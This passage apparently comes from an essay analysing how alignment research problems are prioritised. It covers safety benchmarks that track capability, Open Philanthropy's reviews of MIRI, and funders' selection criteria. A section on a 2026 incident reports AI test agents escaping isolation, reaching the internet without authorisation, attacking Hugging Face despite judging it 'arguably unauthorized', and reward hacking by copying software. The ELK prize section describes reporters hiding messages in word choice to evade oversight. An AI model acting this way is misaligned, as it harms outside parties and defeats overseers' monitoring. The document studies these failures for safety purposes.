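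The same reader observed that problems tend to become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can reproduce them in real models and experiment, so the best time to work on them might be just before AI becomes dangerous. Dai's argument compares equally tractable problems, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between a legible problem researchers can solve and an illegible one they can't.

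Dai reads Christiano's defence of RLHF as an argument that working on a legible problem may also be a step towards solving an illegible one. Dai would ask him whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter worried less about lost time than about solutions that make the illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

ELK includes problems on both sides of this division. Executives can understand the danger of a chatbot that lies about something people can check, but probably not the danger of a predictor whose knowledge nobody can check. A lie detector that worked only where people can check might therefore remove a reason to delay deployment while leaving the second problem unsolved. This would do harm only if lying had been delaying deployment and people mistook the partial solution for a complete one.

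### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers who wait for a problem to be solved need a way to tell when it has been, and many rely on benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether better safety scores reflect anything more than greater general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. The score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

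Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 89% for QuALITY, a reading test used in experiments on overseeing AI. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore improve its results on such a benchmark by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

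More capable models scored worse on other benchmarks. They were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −67% between capability and the safety score. They also tended to be easier to jailbreak and to know more that would help someone make weapons. A general rise in capability can therefore improve many safety scores while increasing the risk of misuse.

The choice of metric can decide whether a benchmark measures capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, 60% of the time when it is 60% confident, and so on. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error in which lower is better, has two parts. If C is the model's confidence and P the actual frequency with which it is right at that confidence,

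Brier score = average of (P − C)² + average of P(1 − P).

Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for each. Their total scores are still 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the other part of the score is lower for the model that is right more often. In the language model data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the calibration part.

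These correlations don't prove that capability causes the better scores, since the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A high one may be good news if it means that a real problem will shrink as models improve, so researchers can work on problems that won't. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes beyond their evidence. They showed that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict these correlations, but they didn't test whether theory helps identify important problems that have no benchmark, such as ELK.

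Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with their general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 on the first nine models tested, so studies of a few models can be very misleading.

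R-Judge's main score also rewards a useless strategy. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, this is 0.69, higher than the scores of five models that could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who chose a model by this score could pick one that never distinguishes the two.

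A safety score may reflect the filters around a model rather than the model itself. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. Such filters protect the public if they are running, but the scores don't show what the models would do without them.

### What failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. Groups of AI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board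 they improvised. The agents attacked outside systems to get answers.

An ELK failure would require the agents to know something important that their overseers could not learn. Here, much of the important information was in the agents' written reasoning. One agent observed that attacking another company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then noted that the goal was still a solution. OpenAI found such passages after the incident, using automated monitors it had improved with lessons from the investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

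OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found that agents were on the internet, which they should not have been able to access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

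The account of these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, which the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers helped check. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings came earlier, in May and June.

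Training also contributed to the problem. One agent, tasked with recreating a piece of software, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was allowed and concluded that it only needed to solve the task. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. This was an outer alignment failure because the reward was wrong. An honest reporter could have revealed the copying to whoever set the reward, but a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could have done so too.

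The agents were also mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them. Many already had the answer the test required, but they had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A perfect solution to ELK would have revealed this belief, and OpenAI could then have corrected it, but the attacks continued because of an error rather than superior knowledge.

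The last column of the table is an inference from these accounts, not a finding by OpenAI or its outside reviewers.

| Episode | What overseers knew or could have learned | Part that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages and internet access, May and June | A team saw both, and a tool later raised an alert | People had information but did not pass it on or act on it |
| The attack on Hugging Face, July | The agents' written reasoning described what they were doing | Isolation and monitoring |
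| Copied software during training | The agent's written reasoning mentioned the copying | The reward |
| Continued attacks after finding the answer | The agents discussed their mistaken belief about the grader | Monitoring, and a test that gave agents no acceptable way to give up |

OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026). The table is consistent with this view. Better isolation would have contained agents that training had encouraged to cheat, and better training might have made isolation less important. ELK does not describe any of the four failures well. Solving it would have helped most in the second and third, where simpler methods might also have worked.

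According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's case may be closer to ELK, since its tests had given no warning. But a test can miss a harmful tendency even if the model has no hidden knowledge of it, because a model may behave differently in a new situation for reasons that its internal activity did not represent beforehand.

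The incidents can't show that ELK failures are rare, because a model that conceals what it knows leaves less for investigators to find. Suppose agents write down their plans in ten incidents but not in ten others, and investigators uncover 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The public record would then contain nine of the first kind and one of the second. Monitors that would have been sufficient in July may also fail if later agents stop writing out their reasoning.

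OpenAI's response offers some evidence about Dai's w. After the breach, it quarantined the research model, delayed its largest training runs and postponed the release of another model, Astra. It had made no such delay after the less conspicuous signals in May and June. The company seems to have slowed down once the failure was public and had harmed somebody else, though it was also worried about Astra's capabilities. It is now putting much more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. This addresses the visible failure, but if it also restores the confidence to deploy, it will do so before anyone knows how to find out what an agent doesn't write down.

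## A funder's review of one theoretical agenda: Open Philanthropy and MIRI

A funder has to judge whether a subproblem matters before anybody has solved it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to make that judgment about MIRI's theoretical research and published its conclusions. Most of the experts' reviews and MIRI's replies are also public.

MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda was a programme of mathematical research into how an AI should reason and make decisions to pursue its objectives reliably, even in situations its programmers never imagined. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that this research would make aligned systems easier to develop later.

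Ontology identification was one of MIRI's research problems, but the review concentrated on two others. The first, logical uncertainty, is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π is already fixed, so under ordinary probability theory the probability that it is 7 is either 0 or 1, but someone who can't calculate the digit should say about 1/10. The second, reflective reasoning, is how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself, such as its own next version.

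### Separating relevance from progress

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for review. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help judge what an additional employee would contribute. Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the first four papers. The academics came from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

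The advisers had to say whether the obstacle that MIRI hoped to overcome was real and important and then, assuming it was, how much the paper helped. The outside academics judged only the argument, its novelty and difficulty, and what it added to the theory of reasoning. This division of labour was sensible because a logician can tell whether a theorem is hard without having a view on AI risk.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers a paper that did well on progress and badly on relevance. It deals with an AI that wants to check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorems prevent a logical system from proving its own consistency, so the AI can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy. The paper's software automatically proves theorems that could help justify a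 chain of such checks, of any chosen length, assuming that certain very large sets exist. The paper did not apply these theorems to an actual self-updating program, which would also need a proof checker that the software seemed to lack. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people worldwide had the background to begin such a project. One adviser called the paper a meaningful step forward on the obstacle, but both advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter, because they expected real AIs to rely on probabilities and rules of thumb rather than proofs.

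A paper on logical uncertainty had the opposite problem. Open Philanthropy's adviser thought flawed reasoning in a powerful AI could be extremely dangerous, though not a likely way for an AI to become unsafe. But the paper did little to reduce the danger, because it guaranteed good probabilities only eventually, given enough time to compute. An AI that had to act sooner could still be certain of something it hadn't proved. Both papers received lukewarm overall ratings as safety research. Better theorems might have answered the criticism of this paper, but not the criticism of the first.

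### The verdicts and the grant

Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers generally did not believe solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

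This condition matters because people who accept it can still disagree about the agenda's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution has a 1% chance of being useful if deep learning produces advanced AI within 20 years and a 20% chance otherwise. Someone who thinks that scenario is 30% likely should put the overall chance at about 14%, while someone who thinks it is 80% likely should put it at about 5%. Much of the disagreement about the agenda's relevance could therefore come from different expectations about how AI will develop, which reading MIRI's papers can't resolve.

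Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It described its judgement of the research's relevance as particularly tentative, and said that some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It made the grant partly because few people were qualified to judge the research, so its assessment might be wrong. Other funders were also unlikely to support the research, so the grant could make a large difference if the work proved valuable. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people, with more varied views, to work on AI risk. It valued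 MIRI's early account of the alignment problem, hoped that a new machine learning agenda might go better, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

Most of these reasons would hold even if solving the stated problems did nothing for safety. Open Philanthropy found that it could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount partly to signal its attitude. The size of a grant is therefore poor evidence of how likely the funder thinks a solution is to reduce risk.

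### MIRI's predictions and replies

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes predictions about the reviews that Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had made beforehand. He gave the paper on logical uncertainty a 20% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer. He thought the advisers had a 45% chance of calling it good progress on MIRI's own agenda, but only a 20% chance of calling it important for AI risk. He gave a related paper, on learning from delayed information, an 8% chance of a good outside rating. He gave the paper on self-checking programs a 10% chance, which was too pessimistic, as it received the most favorable outside review. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative but mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions.

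If reviewers are likely to be unimpressed whether or not the research is valuable, their reaction is weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer would be unimpressed by valuable research 80% of the time and by worthless research 95% of the time. An unimpressed review should then lower the estimated chance that the research is valuable from 20% to about 17%. The predictions of bad reviews aren't evidence in MIRI's favour, because someone whose research was worthless could also make them correctly. They do mean that a funder needs a better test, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews and its long conversations with researchers.

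The reviewers were better placed to settle technical questions than the dispute about relevance, which a more careful proof could not have resolved. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the paper on delayed information. Soares conceded that the proof was lax, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications of the disputed steps.

Soares agreed with the advisers that practical AIs would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people might not understand in any principled way how the first smarter-than-human AIs reasoned. He thought they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align such AIs without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first. Both points of disagreement are bridging assumptions. The second also affects how the advisers' condition applies to the agenda, because MIRI hoped to influence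 whether developers would rely on systems that nobody understood.

Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had made a more modest claim for the work. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to recognise them as unsolved, and after that from the simple ideas at the core of any solutions. For instance, an early proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether people switched it off had failed, but a student who knew about it would understand that a safe off switch was an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky expected the useful ideas to look obvious once somebody had found them. If he was right, the difficulty of MIRI's theorems, which the outside reviewers had to assess, was a poor measure of their value.

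### Dewey's attempt to state the case

A year later, Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, tried to explain why solving MIRI's problems might matter. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the part of the agenda that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. The most convincing argument Dewey could reconstruct had three premises:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
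2. Developers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes in its design.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

Developers should therefore begin by finding such a description. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments, but they found these unpersuasive, and the arguments did not seem to capture MIRI's views. The argument he settled on relies on the record of basic science, in which people such as Faraday and Turing found important truths by pursuing things nobody could explain. It doesn't connect any particular problem, such as logical uncertainty, to a particular disaster.

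Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would apply to real AIs. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or repair faults in an AI system. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, was closely related to MIRI's work but didn't seem to have been useful in this way. An approximation that ran on a real computer might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

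Dewey was also concerned that few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia might explain this, but researchers had taken up some of its other topics, such as corrigibility. As a counterexample, he acknowledged that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he considered it a significant advance in philosophy.

He put the chance at about 20% that a mature version of the research would significantly help developers build aligned AI, if people did relatively little other alignment research. Allowing for other research reduced this to about 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions. His figures imply that in about half the cases where MIRI's work would otherwise help significantly, other research would leave it with little to add. The decision therefore depended on the quality of the alternatives as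 well as on MIRI's research. The alternative he found most promising was to train AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

A 10% chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI could justify a great deal of research. One reader thought it would justify employing every suitable person available. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its work was more promising than it looked. He thought other research would attract more AI researchers to the field, but still wanted to support some of MIRI's work because others were likely to neglect it.

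Soares called the reconstruction a decent summary but changed its third premise. He worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the early-1970s decision to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. He also said that a serious flaw would most likely produce an AI that didn't work, not a catastrophe.

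Dewey then asked for examples of failures that the research would address. A reply explaining MIRI's position listed several, including an AI that misleads its programmers, but said there was usually no simple relationship between one open problem and one failure. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. This is reasonable, since basic science often helps in this way, but it gives a funder little to check before the theory is finished. MIRI's case lacked a chain of steps that critics could attack individually, as they could attack the debate safety case's assumption that debaters aren't holding back. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) was still an attempt to identify the possible arguments for prioritizing the research.

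Another commenter questioned the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and two worked at OpenAI, which had also received an Open Philanthropy grant. The commenter saw no sign that the funder had consulted equally sceptical advisers about OpenAI's grant. Someone else replied that Christiano had begun with MIRI's approach before changing his mind, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. He also tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. This answers the charge that the panel didn't know the research, but four advisers who all expected progress to come from machine learning might still have overlooked the same things.

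### A strong review and larger grants

Logical induction, the result that had been confidential in 2016, changed Open Philanthropy's decision but not its advisers' overall view. Soares had said that two of the reviewed papers were interesting mainly in combination. One described how to keep probabilities consistent with known logical relationships, and the other described how to learn from patterns, such as how often a digit had appeared in π so far. The simplest methods for each conflicted. Logical induction achieved both, and MIRI saw it as evidence that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction.

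In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as enthusiastic. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

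Under the earlier invented numbers, a reviewer is four times as likely to be impressed if the research is valuable (20% against 5%), so one favourable review would raise the chance that it is valuable from 20% to 50%. If nine other independent reviewers had been unimpressed by the same result, the chance would be about 18%, slightly below the initial 20%. But most of the earlier reviewers had read weaker papers and had not seen logical induction, so their lack of enthusiasm should count for less. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make such a grant because of one review, and that MIRI's distinctive perspective and long history in the field mattered too.

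The review was more informative about progress than about relevance. Open Philanthropy presented it as a response to its earlier difficulty judging the technical quality of MIRI's work. A good theorem can make it more likely that its authors will solve their problems, but developers might still have no use for the solutions. The enthusiasm of someone who cared about AI safety was some evidence of relevance, but an argument connecting logical induction to a real system would have been more direct evidence.

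In February 2019, Open Philanthropy made another two-year grant, which came to $2,652,500 after an addition that November. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and disadvantages as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The 2019 grant therefore did not reflect a new argument that solving MIRI's problems would make AI safer. A further grant of $7,703,750 in 2020 brought total general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

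### MIRI's later change of direction

MIRI began keeping much of its research private in 2018. In 2020, it announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024, it was prioritizing public communication and policy because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work independently. The directions that failed were separate from the Agent Foundations agenda, so MIRI had not concluded that the problems reviewed in 2016 were irrelevant.

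Ten years after the review, the most capable AIs are built with deep learning. This fits the advisers' expectations and counts against Soares's hope that basic research might change which kind of AI came first. But the advisers' central claim, that solutions to MIRI's problems would be of little use for such systems, remains a judgement because nobody has a complete set of solutions to try.

People still disagree about the value of this work. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), an early contributor to agent foundations called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to aligning the AIs that companies are developing now. Ngo replied to another sceptic that few people could have imagined theories as simple and powerful as Newton's or Darwin's before they existed. Another participant added that very few researchers had seriously looked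 for such a theory of intelligence. These replies are a reason to keep looking, but they don't make it much more likely that one exists or would help with neural networks.

They also disagree about what a larger grant in 2016 would have achieved. Wei Dai thought it would have supported a plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and said the plan would have failed gracefully anyway because its first step was to solve the theoretical problems. Dai acknowledged that by then MIRI was moving towards an AI with a more limited task. Deciding whether Open Philanthropy gave too little therefore requires settling what MIRI would have done with the money, as well as whether its theory was relevant.

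MIRI's change of direction is also weak evidence about Dewey's estimate. If the agenda had a 10% chance of significantly helping developers, it would fail to do so nine times out of ten. To check whether such estimates are reliable, a funder would need to make them in advance for many agendas and see how often the work proved useful.

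## How funders ask whether a solution would matter

Daniel Dewey could spend about 100 hours on MIRI's research because he was studying only one agenda. A funder that invites anyone to apply may receive hundreds of proposals, so it has to check their relevance by asking applicants a few questions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the UK's AI Security Institute have both published such questions. In 2022, ARC instead offered prizes for progress on ELK.

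### Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals

*Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy's call for work on deep learning systems, closed in January 2022. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. They had to describe:

- (a) the steps of the project;
- (b) what people would learn or gain if it went well;
- (c) how that outcome would help prevent particular alignment failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI takes control from humanity.

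Open Philanthropy wanted most of the proposal to be about (a) and (b), but said it would examine (c) critically.

Questions (b) and (c) separate a project's success from the value of that success. An applicant proposing a lie detector might answer (b) with a detector that works on unfamiliar models, and would then have to explain in (c) how it would stop a model from deceiving its evaluators. But an applicant can answer (c) with a single favourable scenario, and that answer could be sensible whether the project needs one further condition to hold or ten.

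In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives two motivations for the list: making AI agents of nearly human ability safe, and finding techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. Evaluators could ask applicants to connect their proposals to these motivations, but Open Philanthropy had already made much of the judgement about relevance when it chose the areas. It warned that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important research.

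The detailed criteria in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) vary by area. People proposing an entirely new agenda for aligning superintelligence had to show how, "if all the research bets pay off", it would mitigate or avoid scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. They also had to argue that the agenda's central problems were tractable and offered some chance of real-world feedback.

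Assuming that every bet succeeds is a good way to reject agendas that would not help even in the best case. But an agenda that depends on two bets and one that depends on ten could both pass this test, although the second would usually be much less likely to succeed. The requirement to argue for tractability partly corrects for this, but only if evaluators apply it to every bet.

For theoretical work on why trained networks learn what they do, Open Philanthropy excluded research that relied heavily on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers also had to check that real networks did not commonly violate their theoretical claims. It preferred experiments where they could answer the question, but accepted that some questions need theory, such as how a model behaves across more inputs than anyone could search.

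This rule is stricter about realism than about relevance to AI risk. Open Philanthropy also invited research on why networks generalise much better than worst-case theorems guarantee, though it conceded that such questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI". It hoped the answers would lead to better theories of how networks learn, but a theory can describe real networks accurately without giving developers a way to make them safer.

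Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research. It thought the area had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified, and feared that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from off-target ones, so it advised applicants with other options to choose another area. Yet the conceptual work it listed included detailed accounts of how an existing agenda could reduce risk and what intermediate progress that would require. Such an account would spell out the agenda's bridging assumptions, so the funder was discouraging work that could have helped it judge other proposals.

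Open Philanthropy was much warmer towards low probability estimation, which it called one of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It preferred test cases in which ordinary sampling could also measure the probability, so that researchers could check their estimates. Importance sampling had done better in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but the funder was keener on activation extrapolation because that method might still work when a behaviour is too rare for any search to find. Open Philanthropy was using an easily checked problem to develop the method that seemed more likely to help in the dangerous case. Its criteria for this area did not cover who would supply the formal definition of a catastrophe that these methods need.

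### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of government, industry and philanthropic funders. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage:

1. **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem and advances the programme's objectives.
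2. **Feasibility:** the plan is realistic and takes account of what could go wrong.
3. **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
4. **Actionability:** the project has tangible outputs and a route by which other people will use them.
5. **Team:** the researchers have the skills and resources to finish the work.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average is about £450,000 per project.

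Each finalist worked with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal's plan, budget and theory of change (the account of how the results would reduce risk). A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the full proposals. But about 94% of the rejections had already happened at the first stage, when applicants had 500 words to describe the problem, its importance and their solution. Most of the selection therefore took place before anyone worked through a theory of change in detail.

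At that stage, "relevant" mainly meant relevant to UK AISI's priorities, so an applicant could rely on the institute's research agenda for the rest of the argument. In that agenda, UK AISI warns that researchers who can't tell which problems are most critical tend to work on those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable. It tries to avoid this by looking for gaps in safety cases, such as the safety case for debate. It thinks honesty is probably necessary for superintelligent systems to be safe, because a deceptive system could hide crucial information. But it doesn't think honesty is enough to make automated alignment research trustworthy, because an honest AI researcher can still be wrong. The institute also says it chose to focus on honesty partly because honesty is more tractable than other aspects of alignment.

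Applicants saw a list of problems organised by academic discipline. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that some fields have more detail mainly because the institute or its collaborators had worked on them, not because they are more important. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for both formal guarantees and impossibility results about methods for overseeing more capable AIs, so a proof that some method cannot work would count as a useful result.

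This arrangement lets a complexity theorist contribute without first forming a view on AI risk. But if the agenda is wrong about which safety case to build, many projects could lose their value at once. In the discussion of the agenda, a reader who didn't expect debate to work was glad that the agenda still led to broadly useful subproblems. A member of the institute's team agreed that it was important for subproblems to be useful whether or not debate works. A subproblem that appears in several safety cases is a safer choice than one that matters only if debate succeeds, and funders could reasonably ask applicants which kind theirs is.

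UK AISI originally expected to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026. It later wrote on the programme's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

### Paying for progress on ELK

Applicants for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize did not have to argue that their problem was relevant, because ARC had already chosen it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published. Entrants could win without solving ELK, as long as ARC had to assume something new about the world to make their method fail. A method that ARC had not considered could win up to $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

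The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the largest prize on offer.

In one popular family of proposals, entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. They hoped that true answers would help most. But a reporter could give false answers and hide useful information in its choice of words. In judging these proposals, ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so the objection required no new assumption, and the simplest proposals received only honourable mentions.

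Other entrants blocked this trick by limiting the reporter's choice of words and requiring its answers to be consistent. ARC could defeat these proposals only by imagining a reporter that hides messages in its claims about things the cameras don't show, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a further pessimistic assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

The prize therefore rewarded methods that would fail only under more hostile conditions. This has some bearing on safety, since a method that fails only under strange conditions is more likely to work under ordinary ones. But ARC did not ask how likely any of the conditions were. It told entrants that the situations in which its known methods failed "may or may not come up in practice".

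A proposal could also merit a prize even if its author thought it fell far short of a solution. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, would have received $15,000 for his proposals if he had not been on ARC's board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours on them. He said that none excited him as substantive progress on alignment, but that he now understood ELK well enough to nitpick it.

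Helping people reach that level of understanding was one of ARC's main purposes. Another entrant later wrote that they got most of ELK's value from seeing ARC's method of proposals and counterexamples in action. The contest was less successful at finding new ideas. Several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

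The Alignment Research Center's later *prizes for matrix completion problems* set two mathematical questions connected with ARC's search for heuristic explanations. ARC also offered smaller prizes for partial progress and for anything that helped it realise it should give up on a question. Few researchers have a reason to look for evidence that their problem is a dead end, so paying for such evidence could save years of work.

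### Comparing the tests

The table covers only what each funder published. "No" means the funder did not ask for something in its criteria, though evaluators may have raised it in private.

| Test | Conditional benefit: would success reduce risk? | Necessity: does safety require it? | Bridging assumptions: what else must hold? | Early signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 call | Yes, applicants had to explain it | No | Only as part of that explanation | Progress reports every six months |
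| Open Philanthropy, 2025, new agendas | Yes, granting every research bet | No | Partly, through the case for tractability | Some real-world feedback |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025, theory of learning | Partly, the theory had to be applicable to powerful AI | No | The theory's own assumptions had to be realistic | Checks against real networks |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Partly, through relevance to its priorities and finalists' theories of change | No | Not explicitly, though a theory of change may include them | Project risks and milestones |
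| ARC, ELK prize | No | No | No | Counterexamples |

No funder asked whether safety requires solving the subproblem, which is reasonable because a solution can be valuable without being necessary. A more useful question would be whether something else will remove the problem anyway. Open Philanthropy applied a version of this test to research on misbehaving models. It wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, because it expected blunders to become rarer as developers made models more capable.

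The signs of failure that funders did ask for mostly show whether research is making progress, not whether it would still reduce risk. Missed milestones reveal delays, but a project can meet every milestone while the argument for its relevance collapses. Theoretical research can sometimes provide a sharper test. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report on a stronger version of ARC's matching sampling principle. Sampling's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n samples, and the sum

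1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding total finite, which would make it faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. ARC found estimators that do this for several kinds of mathematical object, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim.

The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires estimators to match sampling. But matching sampling isn't enough to measure very rare catastrophes, and the counterexample shows that even a small general advantage over sampling isn't always possible. Any advantage large enough to matter for safety will have to come from the structure of particular networks. A funder could ask theorists to state a conjecture about such an advantage in advance and say what they would do if somebody refuted it.

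### One funded project put to the questions

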